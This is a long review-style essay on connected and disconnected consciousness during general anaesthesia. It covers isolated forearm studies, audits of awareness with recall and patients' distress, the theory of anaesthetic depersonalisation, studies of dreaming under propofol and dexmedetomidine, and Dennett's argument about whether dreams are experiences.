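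The best estimates for ordinary practice are that about one patient in twenty obeys commands under anaesthesia, and about one in nine among young adults. Both estimates are for the minutes around intubation, and the rate in the middle of an operation could be quite different.

### Responding with an "unconscious" EEG

Under propofol or a volatile gas, an EEG from the forehead usually shows large, slow delta waves and faster alpha waves. A similar pattern appears in deep sleep, and anaesthetists widely take it as a sign of unconsciousness. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) decided in advance that a single patient who obeyed a command while showing this pattern would refute that belief.

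Researchers recorded the EEGs of 90 patients at three of the sites in the 2017 cohort. Six patients responded to commands. Three of them responded immediately after intubation, and their EEGs showed strong alpha and delta waves, like those of non-responders at the same hospitals. The other three, all at the third site, responded later and lacked this pattern. They had received ketamine and less gas. None of the depth-of-anaesthesia indices the team calculated reliably distinguished responders from non-responders.

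Three patients are enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions, provided their squeezes were deliberate, but too few to show how often the pattern misleads. A comparison with only six responders could also easily miss a modest difference. A 2021 review, *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia*, offers another possible explanation. Anaesthetists record from the forehead because electrodes attach easily to hairless skin, but activity there may not reflect the rest of the brain. The review also suggests that volatile gases may sometimes change what patients are conscious of without making them unconscious.

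Brain scanning can reveal more. In *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024) anaesthetised 25 healthy volunteers with propofol and a low, constant dose of the opioid remifentanil. They isolated one forearm, gave a muscle relaxant and inserted an airway device. They then lowered the average propofol target from 5.4 to 1.9 micrograms per millilitre. They chose each volunteer's reduced level by an up-and-down procedure, in which one person's response normally determines the next person's dose. After a painful stimulus, they asked each volunteer closed questions. Ten of the 25 responded.

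The team used functional MRI to compare how activity in different brain networks rose and fell together. In responders, the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, was more closely coupled with the default mode network, which is most active when attention turns inward, and less closely with the executive control network. Their auditory and movement networks were also more closely coupled, as might be expected in people who hear a question and answer with a hand. But the dose differed between volunteers, and responders may have had less propofol, so some of these differences could reflect the drug level rather than what the volunteers experienced.

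### Inverse zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. The anaesthetist George Mashour and the philosopher Eric LaRock reversed the idea with their "inverse zombie", which behaves as if unconscious but is having experiences. *Current controversies in intraoperative awareness* (2010) gives the example of a patient who has received a muscle relaxant and too little of a hypnotic. Such patients exist, and a sufficiently good measurement of the brain should distinguish them from unconscious patients.

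Forearm responders look like inverse zombies until someone speaks to them. *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* (2022) takes their answers to show that general anaesthesia often leaves enough consciousness for some voluntary actions. A sceptic could say that the responder is closer to the original zombie, obeying without experiencing anything. A squeeze is a simple action, and the priming experiments suggest that a brain can process a word without the person being aware of it.

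The sceptic's explanation is more plausible for a single squeeze than for a correct reply to "squeeze twice if you are in pain". To give that reply, a patient has to understand a conditional sentence, remember it for a few seconds, check how their body feels and count to two. Doctors accept this kind of behaviour as evidence of consciousness in brain-injured patients who cannot speak. It would be odd to apply a stricter standard to anaesthetised patients just because they later forget. Pandit recounts an extreme case from 1979 in which Tunstall kept a paralysed woman largely awake and conversed with her through her hand throughout the operation. It would be very hard to argue that she experienced nothing, but she was much less deeply anaesthetised than most surgical patients today.

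### Why unparalysed patients hardly ever obey

Responders seldom move until someone asks them to, although a person who woke in pain might be expected to move their working hand. Pandit reports that only about 11 per cent of patients in forearm studies make jerky movements of their own, and these don't always coincide with a painful moment.

Bonhomme and colleagues note that patients given no muscle relaxant can take the same test without a cuff, since both hands can move. Pandit tried this twice, most recently in *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"* (2025), where he also recorded the bispectral index. None of the 300 patients in the two studies moved on command, which is puzzling because their anaesthesia was about as light as in many forearm studies. At the 2017 cohort's rate, about 14 of them should have responded. Some patients without a relaxant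 jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but they still don't follow instructions.

Pandit thinks that paralysis itself rouses the brain. In his theory, when something touches or injures the body, lower brain centres begin a movement and send the cortex a copy of the command, called an efference copy. Sensors in the muscles and skin then send back signals about what happened. The cortex can disregard the event if these signals match the copy, but if the movement fails, as it does under paralysis, the mismatch arouses the cortex.

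On this account, when a lightly anaesthetised patient without a muscle relaxant jerks an arm, the movement matches the motor command and the cortex stays quiet. In a fully paralysed patient, every attempted movement fails and arousal builds, sometimes until the patient is fully awake. A patient with one free forearm is still mostly paralysed, so the mismatch rouses the cortex enough for the patient to understand speech. When the patient then squeezes, the movement matches the motor command, which prevents further arousal. Pandit thinks this may also explain why responders don't appear distressed. He attributes their lack of spontaneous movement partly to the frequent spoken commands, which leave little time for it.

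The theory is ingenious, but Pandit fitted it to results that were already known, and he admits that it does not yet make a testable prediction. He also acknowledges that preparation may matter, because forearm patients usually know beforehand that someone will ask them to squeeze. A simpler explanation may be that many forearm studies test patients just after intubation, whereas Pandit's patients were breathing for themselves, often through a device that sits above the vocal cords and irritates the throat less. A randomised comparison that used the same drugs, airway and commands but gave a relaxant to only some patients would help decide between these explanations.

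Pandit's claim that unparalysed patients never obey commands may also have its first exception. Doctors in Japan gave commands to 100 unparalysed patients under remimazolam, and one woman squeezed when asked to. When then asked to squeeze twice if it hurt, she squeezed only once, so her reply was ambiguous. One response in 100 is still far below the rate in most forearm studies.

If paralysis causes the arousal, the forearm results are weak evidence about patients who have had no muscle relaxant. They are still relevant to everyone who has had one, including patients without a cuff, who have no way to answer.

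### Waking someone by asking

The command itself could wake the patient. Pandit describes patients who lie still during surgery and seem anaesthetised until someone speaks to them and they move. Neuroscience News' *Studying Consciousness Without Affecting It* raises the same concern about sedated volunteers, since a voice may keep them awake longer or rouse them.

One way to avoid the problem is to give the instruction before the drug. Scientific American's *Consciousness Is a Continuum, and Scientists Are Starting to Measure It* describes an experiment in which volunteers squeezed a sensor each time they breathed in and released it as they breathed out. As dexmedetomidine took effect, they missed or mistimed some squeezes and then stopped. About 20 to 30 minutes after the infusion ended, they all began again without a reminder. The researchers found this method more sensitive than spoken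 commands for tracking the loss of connected consciousness. Its use during surgery is limited because a ventilator often controls the patient's breathing, and a patient who is awake may forget the task or give it up.

A patient woken by the command is nonetheless conscious while answering, and any pain they report is real. But their squeeze doesn't show that they were conscious before the command. If commands wake some patients, multiplying the number of responders by the length of their operations would overstate how much forgotten experience occurs under anaesthesia. Intubation and incision are much stronger stimuli than a voice, though, and might rouse a patient without anyone speaking.

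### When the hand stays still

Pandit considers the absence of a response the most useful result for an anaesthetist. He would regard a patient who neither moves spontaneously nor obeys repeated commands as adequately anaesthetised, however little drug they had received. In his account, both kinds of response disappear above about one MAC (minimum alveolar concentration), the gas concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. This is reassuring about patients at ordinary surgical doses, but it is evidence about movement and obedience. His standard of adequacy also does not require the absence of all experience.

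Even a connected patient may fail to squeeze. Linassi and colleagues warn that the test can miss people whose forearm is very weak or whose free arm is the non-dominant one. Others may hear the command but be too confused to act on it, or choose not to. This is partly why Sanders and colleagues called their 4.6 per cent a conservative estimate.

A person can follow an instruction without moving. In *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* (2018), researchers gave five volunteers gradually increasing doses of propofol in a scanner and asked them to imagine playing tennis, finding their way around or squeezing a ball. One volunteer's brain activity still showed signs of deliberate imagery after their hand had stopped responding. A still hand is even weaker evidence against disconnected consciousness, because a patient absorbed in a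 dream may never hear the command. The forearm test could not have detected the inner experiences that most volunteers described in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*.

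## Waking during surgery: what patients report and whether they suffer

Patients in forearm experiments can respond only by squeezing, but the few patients who wake during surgery and remember it can describe the experience in their own words. Their experience is called awareness with recall, which means connected consciousness during intended general anaesthesia that the patient later remembers. Anaesthetists often shorten the term to "awareness". *Intraoperative Awareness* (Mashour, Orser and Avidan, 2011) uses that word only where there is both consciousness and explicit memory, which excludes a patient who obeyed a command and forgot it.

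### How often patients remember

Researchers usually look for awareness with the Brice interview, which dates from 1970. The interviewer asks directly whether the patient remembers anything from the operation, and often asks again days or weeks later. Mashour and colleagues describe two large studies of this kind, which found 19 cases among 11,785 patients and 25 among 19,575. The combined rate is about one patient in 700.

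*5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) put the rate of remembered awareness at one in 19,600, about 27 times lower than in the interview studies. Local coordinators in public hospitals throughout the UK and Ireland passed on every new report from a patient who remembered being awake. The audit's organisers then divided the number of reports by an estimate of how many anaesthetics the hospitals had given.

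Much of the gap probably arises because patients aren't asked. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* cites a comparison in which Brice-style questions found five times as many cases as asking patients the next day whether they were satisfied with their anaesthetic. NAP5's patients had to raise the subject themselves. Cook, Andrade and colleagues (2014) analysed the patients' experiences for the audit and mention one who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule. A quarter of the reports came a year or more after the operation, and one came after 45 years. Memories can also take time to surface. In one of the interview studies, staff found six cases in the recovery room and five more one to two weeks later.

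A recent heart-surgery trial shows how much spontaneous reporting can miss. None of its 19,768 patients volunteered a memory of being awake. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* (Guo, Cheng and Yi, 2026) calculates that 80 to 300 cases would be expected at the usual rates for heart surgery, and about one at NAP5's rate.

Interviews may also overcount cases, because leading questions sometimes give people false memories. Cook and colleagues say nobody knows whether a Brice interview ever does this. Still, the interview figure is probably the more accurate one.

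Two newer studies used interviews. In 2017 and 2018, researchers questioned 3,115 obstetric patients in England three times over 30 days and found 12 cases. The rate for caesareans was one in 212, compared with one in 670 in NAP5. *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery* (Jhanji, Booth and colleagues, 2026) randomised 2,508 patients aged 50 or over to propofol or an anaesthetic gas and found two certain or probable cases, both with propofol. That is about one in 1,250, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 350 to one in 10,000. The trial also provides little evidence about younger adults, who are at higher risk. THRIVE, a trial of 13,000 patients that was still running when *ETHER* (2026) described it, should give a better comparison of the two methods.

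### What they remember

Cook and colleagues analysed 141 NAP5 reports that the audit's panel had accepted as at least possible cases. Patients typically mentioned two experiences.

| Experience | Share of reports |
|---|---:|
| Being unable to move | 42% |
| Being unable to communicate | 41% |
| Noises or voices | 37% |
| Touch without pain | 21% |
| The breathing tube going in | 21% |
| Pain | 18% |
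| Being unable to breathe, or suffocating | 11% |
| Moving or being moved | 9% |
| Something dreamlike | 5% |
| Seeing something | 3% |

These are minimum figures, because a patient who didn't mention pain may still have felt it. Three-quarters of the episodes lasted less than five minutes by the patient's own estimate, although one lasted about three hours. Two-thirds happened while the patient was going under or coming round, and these patients usually complained of paralysis, touch and sounds. Among the 43 patients who woke during the surgery itself, the most common experience was pain combined with paralysis. Four patients said they had feared they were dying, and two believed they were already dead.

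The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Accidental Awareness during General Anaesthesia in the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2014) opens with a woman's account of waking during a routine dental operation when she was twelve. She heard the surgeons chatting and found that she couldn't move. She tried to move her eyes, then her toes, and wondered whether she was about to die. Afterwards she repeated parts of the surgeons' conversation to the staff, who turned pale but told her she had imagined it. For about fifteen years she had nightmares in which a monster leapt on her and paralysed her. The nightmares stopped when she connected them with the operation.

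### The part played by muscle relaxants

In NAP5, awareness was about 17 times as common with a muscle relaxant (one case in 8,200 anaesthetics) as without one (one in 135,900). A relaxant hides the movements that would warn the anaesthetist to give more hypnotic. It may also rouse the brain, as Pandit's theory proposes.

The true effect is probably smaller than seventeenfold. In one of the interview studies that Mashour and colleagues describe, the rate was 0.18 per cent with a relaxant and 0.10 per cent without. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only 19 cases, but the contrast with NAP5 suggests that relaxants also affect which patients report waking. Someone who lay awake and paralysed is much more likely to complain than someone who briefly heard voices and could move.

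Patients often find the paralysis worse than the pain. Pandit suggests this is because pain is familiar, while being unable to move is new to them and can feel like entombment. Paralysis was the main cause of distress for 67 per cent of the distressed patients in the audit. But volunteers who know what to expect can tolerate it fairly well, although feeling unable to breathe still tends to upset them. Some patients in the audit coped better because they guessed what had gone wrong, or because staff noticed and explained. Cook and colleagues therefore advise anaesthetists to talk reassuringly to any patient they suspect is awake, and consider this probably more important than giving a drug to erase the memory.

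Expectations also matter when patients are not paralysed. An American registry of awareness cases included many patients who had expected to be unconscious but received only sedation, which often leaves people awake. About three-quarters of them had been distressed. People join such a registry because something troubled them, so this figure can't be generalised to all sedated patients.

### Lasting harm

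The audit's panel judged that 51 per cent of patients had been distressed at the time and that 41 per cent had suffered moderate or severe harm afterwards. Typical after-effects were flashbacks, nightmares, poor sleep, and avoiding reminders such as lying flat. Distress predicted harm far better than the type of sensation or the length of the episode did. Of the 70 distressed patients, 55 had lasting harm, compared with 2 of the 68 who were not distressed.

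These figures exaggerate how closely distress during the event and later harm go together, because the panel judged both from the same reports, sometimes years after the operation. A patient who still has nightmares is likely to describe the original event as terrifying, and a panel that reads about the nightmares is likely to agree. Even so, distress probably does cause much of the later harm.

Estimates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) vary widely. In the best-known follow-up, five of seven patients met the criteria, and some of the five had reported no symptoms in the first month. Four of the 12 women in the English obstetric study had a provisional diagnosis. Guo and colleagues note that the older estimates of 30 to 70 per cent came from small studies, which didn't always separate symptoms on a questionnaire from a clinical diagnosis. Rates are much lower in newer studies that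 used systematic interviews.

Surgery can also be traumatic without any awareness. In unpublished data that Cook and colleagues cite, a symptom checklist found PTSD symptoms in 43 per cent of patients who had been aware and about 16 per cent of surgical patients who hadn't. On those figures, awareness accounts for well over half of the symptoms among aware patients.

### Being aware without minding

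About half of the patients in the audit were not distressed, including a few who felt pain while paralysed. Researchers classify these reports on a scale with separate grades for sounds, touch, pain, paralysis, and paralysis with pain, and can add the letter D to any grade if the patient was distressed.

Sleigh, Warnaby and Tracey (2018), in *General anaesthesia as fragmentation of selfhood*, think that anaesthetics themselves can produce this indifference, in a state they call anaesthetic depersonalisation. They divide the self into parts that a drug can remove separately. The most basic is a bare sense of existing. Added to it are a continuing life story, the sense of being able to act, and higher abilities such as reflecting on one's own thoughts. There is also what they call sentience, the ability to connect a sensation with oneself and so to feel it. (Many philosophers use that word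 for experience in general, which is not what is meant here.)

They argue that self-awareness fades at least as early as agency and bodily feeling in natural sleep, but that agency and bodily feeling often go first under anaesthesia. The patient may know that they exist, understand speech and even squeeze a hand when asked, but they don't experience the touch of the knife as happening to them and have no urge to respond.

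The proposed basis is the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain. It belongs to the salience network, which picks out important events and links signals from the body to the sense of self. Damage to different parts of the insula can take away anxiety, the will to act or the feeling that a limb is one's own. In an earlier imaging study by the same group, volunteers stopped responding to commands at a propofol concentration of about 2 micrograms per millilitre. At that concentration, the upper (dorsal) part of the anterior insula responded less to stimulation, although the slow waves of deep anaesthesia did not yet dominate the EEG. Connections within the back of the cortex, which the team associates with the bare sense of existing, survived at twice that concentration. The salience network also stays relatively intact in deep sleep and under dexmedetomidine,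 which would explain why people wake so easily from both.

The imaging fits the loss of response better than the loss of distress. Propofol mainly suppressed the dorsal part of the anterior insula, which Sleigh and colleagues link to attention, citing separate work on awake volunteers. The same work links the lower (ventral) part to the intensity of emotion. They concede that the ventral part, which was better preserved, might still allow some emotional experience. A patient too inattentive to answer might therefore still feel bad.

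### Pain without unpleasantness

Opioids are a better-established example of sensation without suffering. Dennett discussed the common observation that patients given morphine often say the pain is still there but they no longer mind it. If they are right, pain has at least two components: a sensation with a place and an intensity, and an unpleasantness that makes the person want it to stop.

Brain imaging supports the distinction. Sleigh and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which researchers used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant volunteers found painful heat. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, another part of the salience network, changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in the cortex that registers where the body is touched did not. Propofol, low-dose ketamine and the opioid remifentanil all reduce activity in the insula.

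The comparison makes anaesthetic depersonalisation more plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for morphine's effect. A patient on morphine can say that the pain is there but doesn't bother them. Nobody has obtained a comparable statement from a patient during an operation, so the claim that these patients don't mind rests on how they behave and on the reports of the few who remember.

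It is also hard to tell which drug prevented the pain. In the trial by Jhanji and colleagues, 84 per cent of the patients on propofol and 45 per cent of those on gas received an opioid infusion, and 78 per cent of all patients also had regional anaesthesia, such as a spinal injection. If a patient wakes under such a mixture and feels no pain, the reason may be the opioid or the regional anaesthesia rather than the hypnotic's effect on the insula.

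### Calm or merely passive

Sleigh and colleagues describe forearm responders as typically passive and apparently free of pain. But when researchers asked, nearly half of the responders in the larger recent studies signalled that they were in pain. Some may have felt pain without minding it, since the question was about pain, not distress. Still, an aware patient's stillness clearly doesn't show that they are comfortable.

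If the theory is right that anaesthesia removes agency, a suffering patient might lie still because they lack the initiative to signal. Sleigh and colleagues list two separate states that may occur under anaesthesia: experience without emotion or pain, and experience without will. They compare the second to akinetic mutism, a condition in which brain-damaged patients are awake but hardly move or speak. An observer could not tell the two states apart by waiting for the patient to move.

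The patients who suffered badly are also a problem for the theory. Of the 22 in the audit who felt pain while paralysed, 17 were distressed. Defenders of the theory can reply that these patients had too little anaesthetic to suppress the insula, and underdosing is the main cause of awareness. But this reply is circular if the only evidence of a sufficient dose is that the patient was calm.

The audit also included a small group whom staff had paralysed by mistake without giving any anaesthetic. Of these patients, 65 per cent were distressed, against 51 per cent in the main group. So about a third of those who were awake and paralysed with no hypnotic were apparently not distressed, and the insula theory can't explain why. Some of the gap between the groups could be due to differences in how long the episodes lasted, when they happened and what staff explained to the patients. At most, the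 comparison suggests that a partly effective anaesthetic removes a modest share of the distress in the cases that patients remember.

To test the theory properly, researchers would have to ask forearm responders whether they feel pain and whether it bothers them, then compare the answers with activity in the insula. For now, depersonalisation is a reasonable explanation for some calm patients, but it is unproven for most. Sleigh and colleagues suggest that suppressing bodily feeling may be a sufficient goal for anaesthesia if preventing distress is what matters, but an anaesthetist who adopted that goal too early could leave some patients suffering.

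### Whether forgotten awareness is usually painful

The cases patients remember are a tiny and unusual sample of all cases of awareness. About one patient in twenty obeys a command just after intubation, while about one in 700 remembers being awake. If both figures applied to the same patients, about 97 per cent of those who were aware would forget it.

Patients who remember have probably suffered more, on average, than those who forget. Stress can strengthen a memory, and a patient who had too little hypnotic is likely both to feel more and to remember more. A typical forgotten episode may therefore be milder than the audit's cases, half of which were not distressing. But forearm patients have one hand free and usually know that someone will speak to them. A fully paralysed patient who wakes unexpectedly has neither comfort, so ordinary forgotten awareness may be more frightening than the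 forearm experiments suggest.

Forgetting is weaker evidence that a patient felt less when the drug they were given acts mainly on memory. Guo and colleagues discuss a review in which benzodiazepines appeared to cut awareness with recall by about three-quarters, though the review rated the evidence as very uncertain. Even if the figure is right, the drugs may have kept some patients unconscious and only made others forget, as in Dennett's imagined mixture. Benzodiazepines do not relieve pain, so patients who were awake but forgot could have hurt as much as those who remember.

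Pain is common enough around intubation that we shouldn't assume forgotten awareness is harmless, though the evidence doesn't show that it is usually painful. There are no good figures for the surgery itself. How much a patient hurts during a forgotten episode probably depends more on their opioids and nerve blocks than on whether they will remember it.

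## Dreams during anaesthesia

Far more patients wake from surgery remembering a dream than remembering the surgery. The dreamers know nothing of what happened in the operating theatre but describe a holiday, a day at work or a conversation with a relative. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) defines anaesthesia dreaming as subjective experience, other than awareness of the operation, that occurs between the onset of anaesthesia and the return of awareness of the surroundings. On this definition, it is a form of disconnected consciousness.

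If people do dream while unresponsive under anaesthesia, lying still does not prove that they are unconscious. But the evidence comes almost entirely from what they say after waking, which leaves doubt about when they dreamed, and even whether they dreamed at all.

### How common the dreams are

Sikka and colleagues reviewed 157 studies from 1921 to 2024, with 87,866 participants. In large clinical trials, typically 3 to 8 per cent of patients remembered a dream. In experiments on healthy volunteers, the figure was often 40 to 80 per cent. However, the review includes only 16 papers on such experiments, and many share data, so they cover just ten separate groups with 356 people.

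The rates also vary with the drug. The table gives the lowest and highest rates that Sikka and colleagues found.

| Drug | Adult patients | Volunteers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ketamine | 0–95% | 44–100% |
| Propofol | 0–64% | 0–77% |
| Dexmedetomidine | 3–41% | 36–93% |
| Inhaled gases | 0–60%, mostly 3–8% | 11–60% (sevoflurane) |

The ranges are too wide for the drug to be the only influence. Still, every clinical study in adults with a dreaming rate of 65 per cent or more used ketamine or a close relative. Studies that compared drugs directly tended to find more dreams with propofol than with the gases.

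Most of the dreams are pleasant and fairly ordinary. Common subjects are family, friends, work, travel and beaches. Hospitals and operations also come up, usually without distress. Of the 90 clinical studies in adults that described the mood or content of the dreams, only nine found more unpleasant dreams than pleasant ones. Ketamine dreams are stranger, and nightmares seem to be more likely. People may feel that they are floating or leaving their bodies, see distorted shapes and intense colours, or believe they are dying. Patients who had unpleasant dreams were less willing to have the same anaesthetic again, so an experience can matter to a patient even when it has nothing to do with the surgery.

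Awareness during surgery can't explain most of the dreams patients remember from anaesthesia. In the three largest studies, 3 to 8 per cent of patients remembered a dream and only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent remembered being aware. Anaesthetists used to worry that a dream was a sign of too little anaesthetic, or a garbled memory of being awake. Sikka and colleagues conclude in their review that dreaming is not associated with awareness of surgery. This is a little too firm, because few studies have tested it and the review lists one that found an association.

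### Waking people to ask

A dream may fade long before a patient is interviewed in the recovery room. Serial awakening, a method from sleep research, shortens the delay. Researchers hold the drug at a steady level, leave the volunteer alone until the volunteer stops responding, then rouse them and immediately ask what they were experiencing. The researchers can repeat this if the volunteer drifts off again at the same dose, and can compare the brain activity just before each waking with the report that follows.

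In *Dreaming and awareness during dexmedetomidine- and propofol-induced unresponsiveness* (2018), Radek, Kallionpää and colleagues gave 23 volunteers dexmedetomidine and 24 propofol, raising the dose in steps until each volunteer stopped responding. They tried to rouse the volunteer with the drug still running, and repeated the attempt if the volunteer became unresponsive again. Finally, they increased the drug concentration by half, stopped the infusion and interviewed the volunteer on recovery.

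The researchers obtained 93 interviews, and 84 per cent included an experience from the unresponsive period (90 per cent with dexmedetomidine and 74 per cent with propofol). Something dreamlike appeared in 86 per cent of the reports from these periods. Awareness of the surroundings was rare and coincided with brief arousals. The researchers also played emotional sounds to the unresponsive volunteers. Nobody mentioned the sounds spontaneously, but volunteers given dexmedetomidine later recognised 42 per cent of them, while those given propofol recognised 15 per cent.

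Radek and colleagues conclude that anaesthetic-induced unresponsiveness "does not induce unconsciousness". This conclusion is too general, because only people who wake up can give a report. At the first dose that made volunteers unresponsive, the team could rouse 18 of the 23 on dexmedetomidine but only 10 of the 24 on propofol. The other 14 on propofol may have been dreaming or experiencing nothing. *Decreased thalamic activity is a correlate for disconnectedness during anesthesia* (Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2023), an imaging study, has the same problem. In that study, 5 of 11 volunteers described disconnected experiences after sevoflurane, but another 19 unresponsive volunteers gave no interview.

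### A comparison with sleep

Katja Valli, Linda Radek and colleagues then compared anaesthetic dreams with those of ordinary sleep in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*. They studied 39 young men in a brain scanner, 20 on dexmedetomidine and 19 on propofol. They tested responsiveness by playing ten sentences, some with an absurd last word, and asking the men to squeeze one handle if the ending made sense and the other if it didn't. They counted a man as unresponsive if he answered none of the ten.

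After a scan, a researcher called the participant's name, nudged his shoulder and asked whether he had had a dream. A fuller interview followed about seven and a half minutes later, after another scan. As in the earlier experiment, the last round used a dose 50% higher, and the interview took place after recovery. About 18 weeks later, 37 of the men came back after 30 hours without sleep. The team let them fall asleep in the scanner and woke them from non-REM sleep, the stages without the rapid eye movements that accompany the most vivid dreaming.

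| What the men reported | After a drug | After non-REM sleep |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interviews | 76 | 73 |
| A specific experience | 53 (70%) | 47 (64%) |
| An experience, but no memory of its content | 7 (9%) | 5 (7%) |
| No experience | 16 (21%) | 21 (29%) |

The rates for the two drugs were also similar. Only three of the 53 detailed reports after a drug included awareness of something that happened in the room while the man was unresponsive.

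The 70 per cent figure depends on a broad definition of experience during the unresponsive period. Valli and colleagues distinguished dreaming, which was not directly connected with the laboratory, from memory incorporation, in which the man experienced people, objects or sensations he had already met there. One man reported that his girlfriend sat beside him in the scanner room while they discussed their holiday plans, which combines the two. Memory incorporation appeared in 47 of the 53 reports and dreaming in 33. The men described a dream in the ordinary sense in 43 per cent of interviews after a drug and 33 per cent of those after sleep.

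It is hard to tell when some of the incorporated material was experienced. In 15 interviews, men who had at first denied dreaming later described something from the research setting. They may not have thought of it as a dream, but they had also just spent several minutes awake in the scanner. Valli and colleagues acknowledge that the men could have confused what they noticed then with what came before. The researchers also suggest that a few of these experiences may have been connected, with a real sound or touch blending into a dream.

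### Light doses and deeper ones

Valli and colleagues consider their doses closer to mild or moderate sedation than to surgical anaesthesia. Their average propofol target was 1.8 micrograms per millilitre at first and 2.7 in the final round. In their forearm experiment, Montupil and colleagues began at an average of 5.4 and also gave an opioid. Valli's volunteers did not have surgery, so the experiment can't show how surgical pain would affect a dream.

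Serial awakening also tends to select the more lightly sedated people. At the first unresponsive dose, the men the team could rouse had a median of 1.2 micrograms of propofol per millilitre of blood, compared with 2.1 for those the team could not rouse. Researchers can ask volunteers about deep anaesthesia only after letting it lighten, and by then the volunteers have passed through another state.

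Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures to capture dreaming*, sedated 20 volunteers somewhat more deeply. They gave enough propofol that waking the volunteers took a loud call and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle, though the median target was still only 2.0. Of 52 attempts to wake them, 24 produced a report of experience (one volunteer said, "I was part of that wolf pack"), 5 a report of no experience, and 23 no usable answer.

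To guard against invented answers, the team repeatedly told volunteers that a report of no experience was just as interesting. After each waking, they also tested short-term memory and asked which countries a mixture of real and made-up cities were in. The volunteers could repeat a short list of words and rarely invented a country for a fictional city. This makes the 24 positive reports more believable, but 23 answers are still missing, and those could easily be from the most deeply sedated volunteers.

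### Encouraging surgical patients to dream

Surgical patients can report dreams nearly as often as volunteers if staff prepare for it. *Feasibility of a Multicomponent Protocol to Promote Dreaming during Surgical Anesthesia* (Sikka, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with 474 patients having planned operations. Staff told patients beforehand that they might dream, used propofol for the last part of the anaesthesia and watched the EEG as the drug wore off. They tried to leave each patient undisturbed for at least ten minutes before waking, and asked about dreams immediately after.

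Of the 452 patients interviewed, 69 per cent reported a dream. Among the 57 for whom staff followed every step, 93 per cent did. Most of the dreams were positive, and nobody remembered being aware of the surgery. The hardest step was the ten quiet minutes, which staff achieved for only 14 per cent of patients.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which step produced the dreams. Patients who had a quiet ending may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Simply mentioning dreams could matter too. Sikka, Hu and Heifets found four studies on the question, and in three of them patients reported more dreams if staff had encouraged them to imagine a favourite place or expect a dream. The suggestion might change what people experience, help them remember it or make them more willing to call a vague impression a dream.

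The protocol is better evidence about waking up than about the operation. According to Stanford's *Anesthesia dreams show promise for treating PTSD* (2026), it leaves the anaesthetic unchanged during surgery and tapers it slowly at the end. Sikka told Stanford Medicine (2024) that the aim is to keep the patient sedated while the cortex becomes more active. The dream may last only a few minutes, though it can feel much longer.

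### When the dreams happen

Many anaesthetists think that surgical patients dream only as they come round. *Dreaming during anesthesia and anesthetic depth in elective surgery patients* (Leslie, Skrzypek et al., 2007) found that dreaming was unrelated to the depth of anaesthesia in almost all cases. Because the dreams resembled those of sleep, the team suggested that they occur during recovery, when patients are sedated or naturally asleep.

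The length of the anaesthetic makes little difference either. Of the 12 clinical studies in adults that looked for an effect, 11 found none. This counts against the idea that patients dream throughout an operation and remember those dreams, since longer operations should then produce more reports. It also fits continuous dreaming with poor memory, because people who forget each dream within minutes would remember only the last one, however long the operation took.

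Dreams can occur before the drug starts to wear off, at least under light sedation. Radek and colleagues found no difference between reports during a steady infusion and reports after recovery. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* suggests that volunteers in an earlier experiment, which also increased the drug gradually, may have had their experiences while the concentration was still very low. Serial awakening reduces this problem, because a second interview at the same dose covers only the time since the first. A dream could still form in the few seconds it takes to rouse someone.

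Sikka, Hu and Heifets say that dreams reported after surgical doses of anaesthetic may reflect experience during the operation or only as the patient wakes, and that existing studies can't show which.

### A memory without an experience

In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), Dennett raised a more radical doubt about ordinary dreams. He pointed out that the brain might put a finished story into memory, like a recorded cassette being loaded, without the sleeper experiencing any of it. The person would then wake seeming to remember a dream. Most people assume instead that a sleeper experiences a series of events, stores some of them in memory and recalls them on waking. Dennett's proposal is the reverse of his case of the patient given curare and an amnestic, who has an experience but no memory of it.

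Both accounts predict the same report. The dreamer can't tell which is correct by thinking harder about the dream, because the memory is their only evidence.

Dennett also pointed to dreams whose plot builds up to a noise in the real world. Someone might dream of a long trial that ends with the bang of the judge's gavel, and wake to find that a door has just slammed. The dreamer could hardly have known that the door would slam. If the brain produced the whole story after the noise, there is no coincidence to explain. Or the sleeper may have been dreaming about something else, and the noise may have changed how they remembered the earlier part. People are also likely to remember the dreams that end so neatly and forget the others.

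The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that dreams could not be experiences during sleep, because the only criterion for having dreamed is the report afterwards. Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, replies that analysing the word "dream" can't settle whether there is something it is like to dream. Dennett thought Malcolm's approach too drastic, and his own argument against dreams as experiences is harder to dismiss because he treated the question as empirical.

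Sleep research provides some evidence against the idea that dreams are composed on waking. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman woke sleepers 27 times during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and were told detailed dreams 20 times. Sleepers woken at other times often reported nothing. If people made up their dreams on waking, the preceding stage of sleep should matter much less. But Dennett could still say that the brain composes the story during REM sleep, without any experience, and stores it.

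Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, provide a better reply. In experiments since the 1970s, some have moved their eyes in a prearranged pattern while EEG and muscle recordings showed that they were asleep, and after waking they have described making the signal. A story loaded into memory on waking would not explain a deliberate signal made several minutes earlier. Any remaining doubt about whether the sleeper experienced anything while signalling would apply equally to people who are awake.

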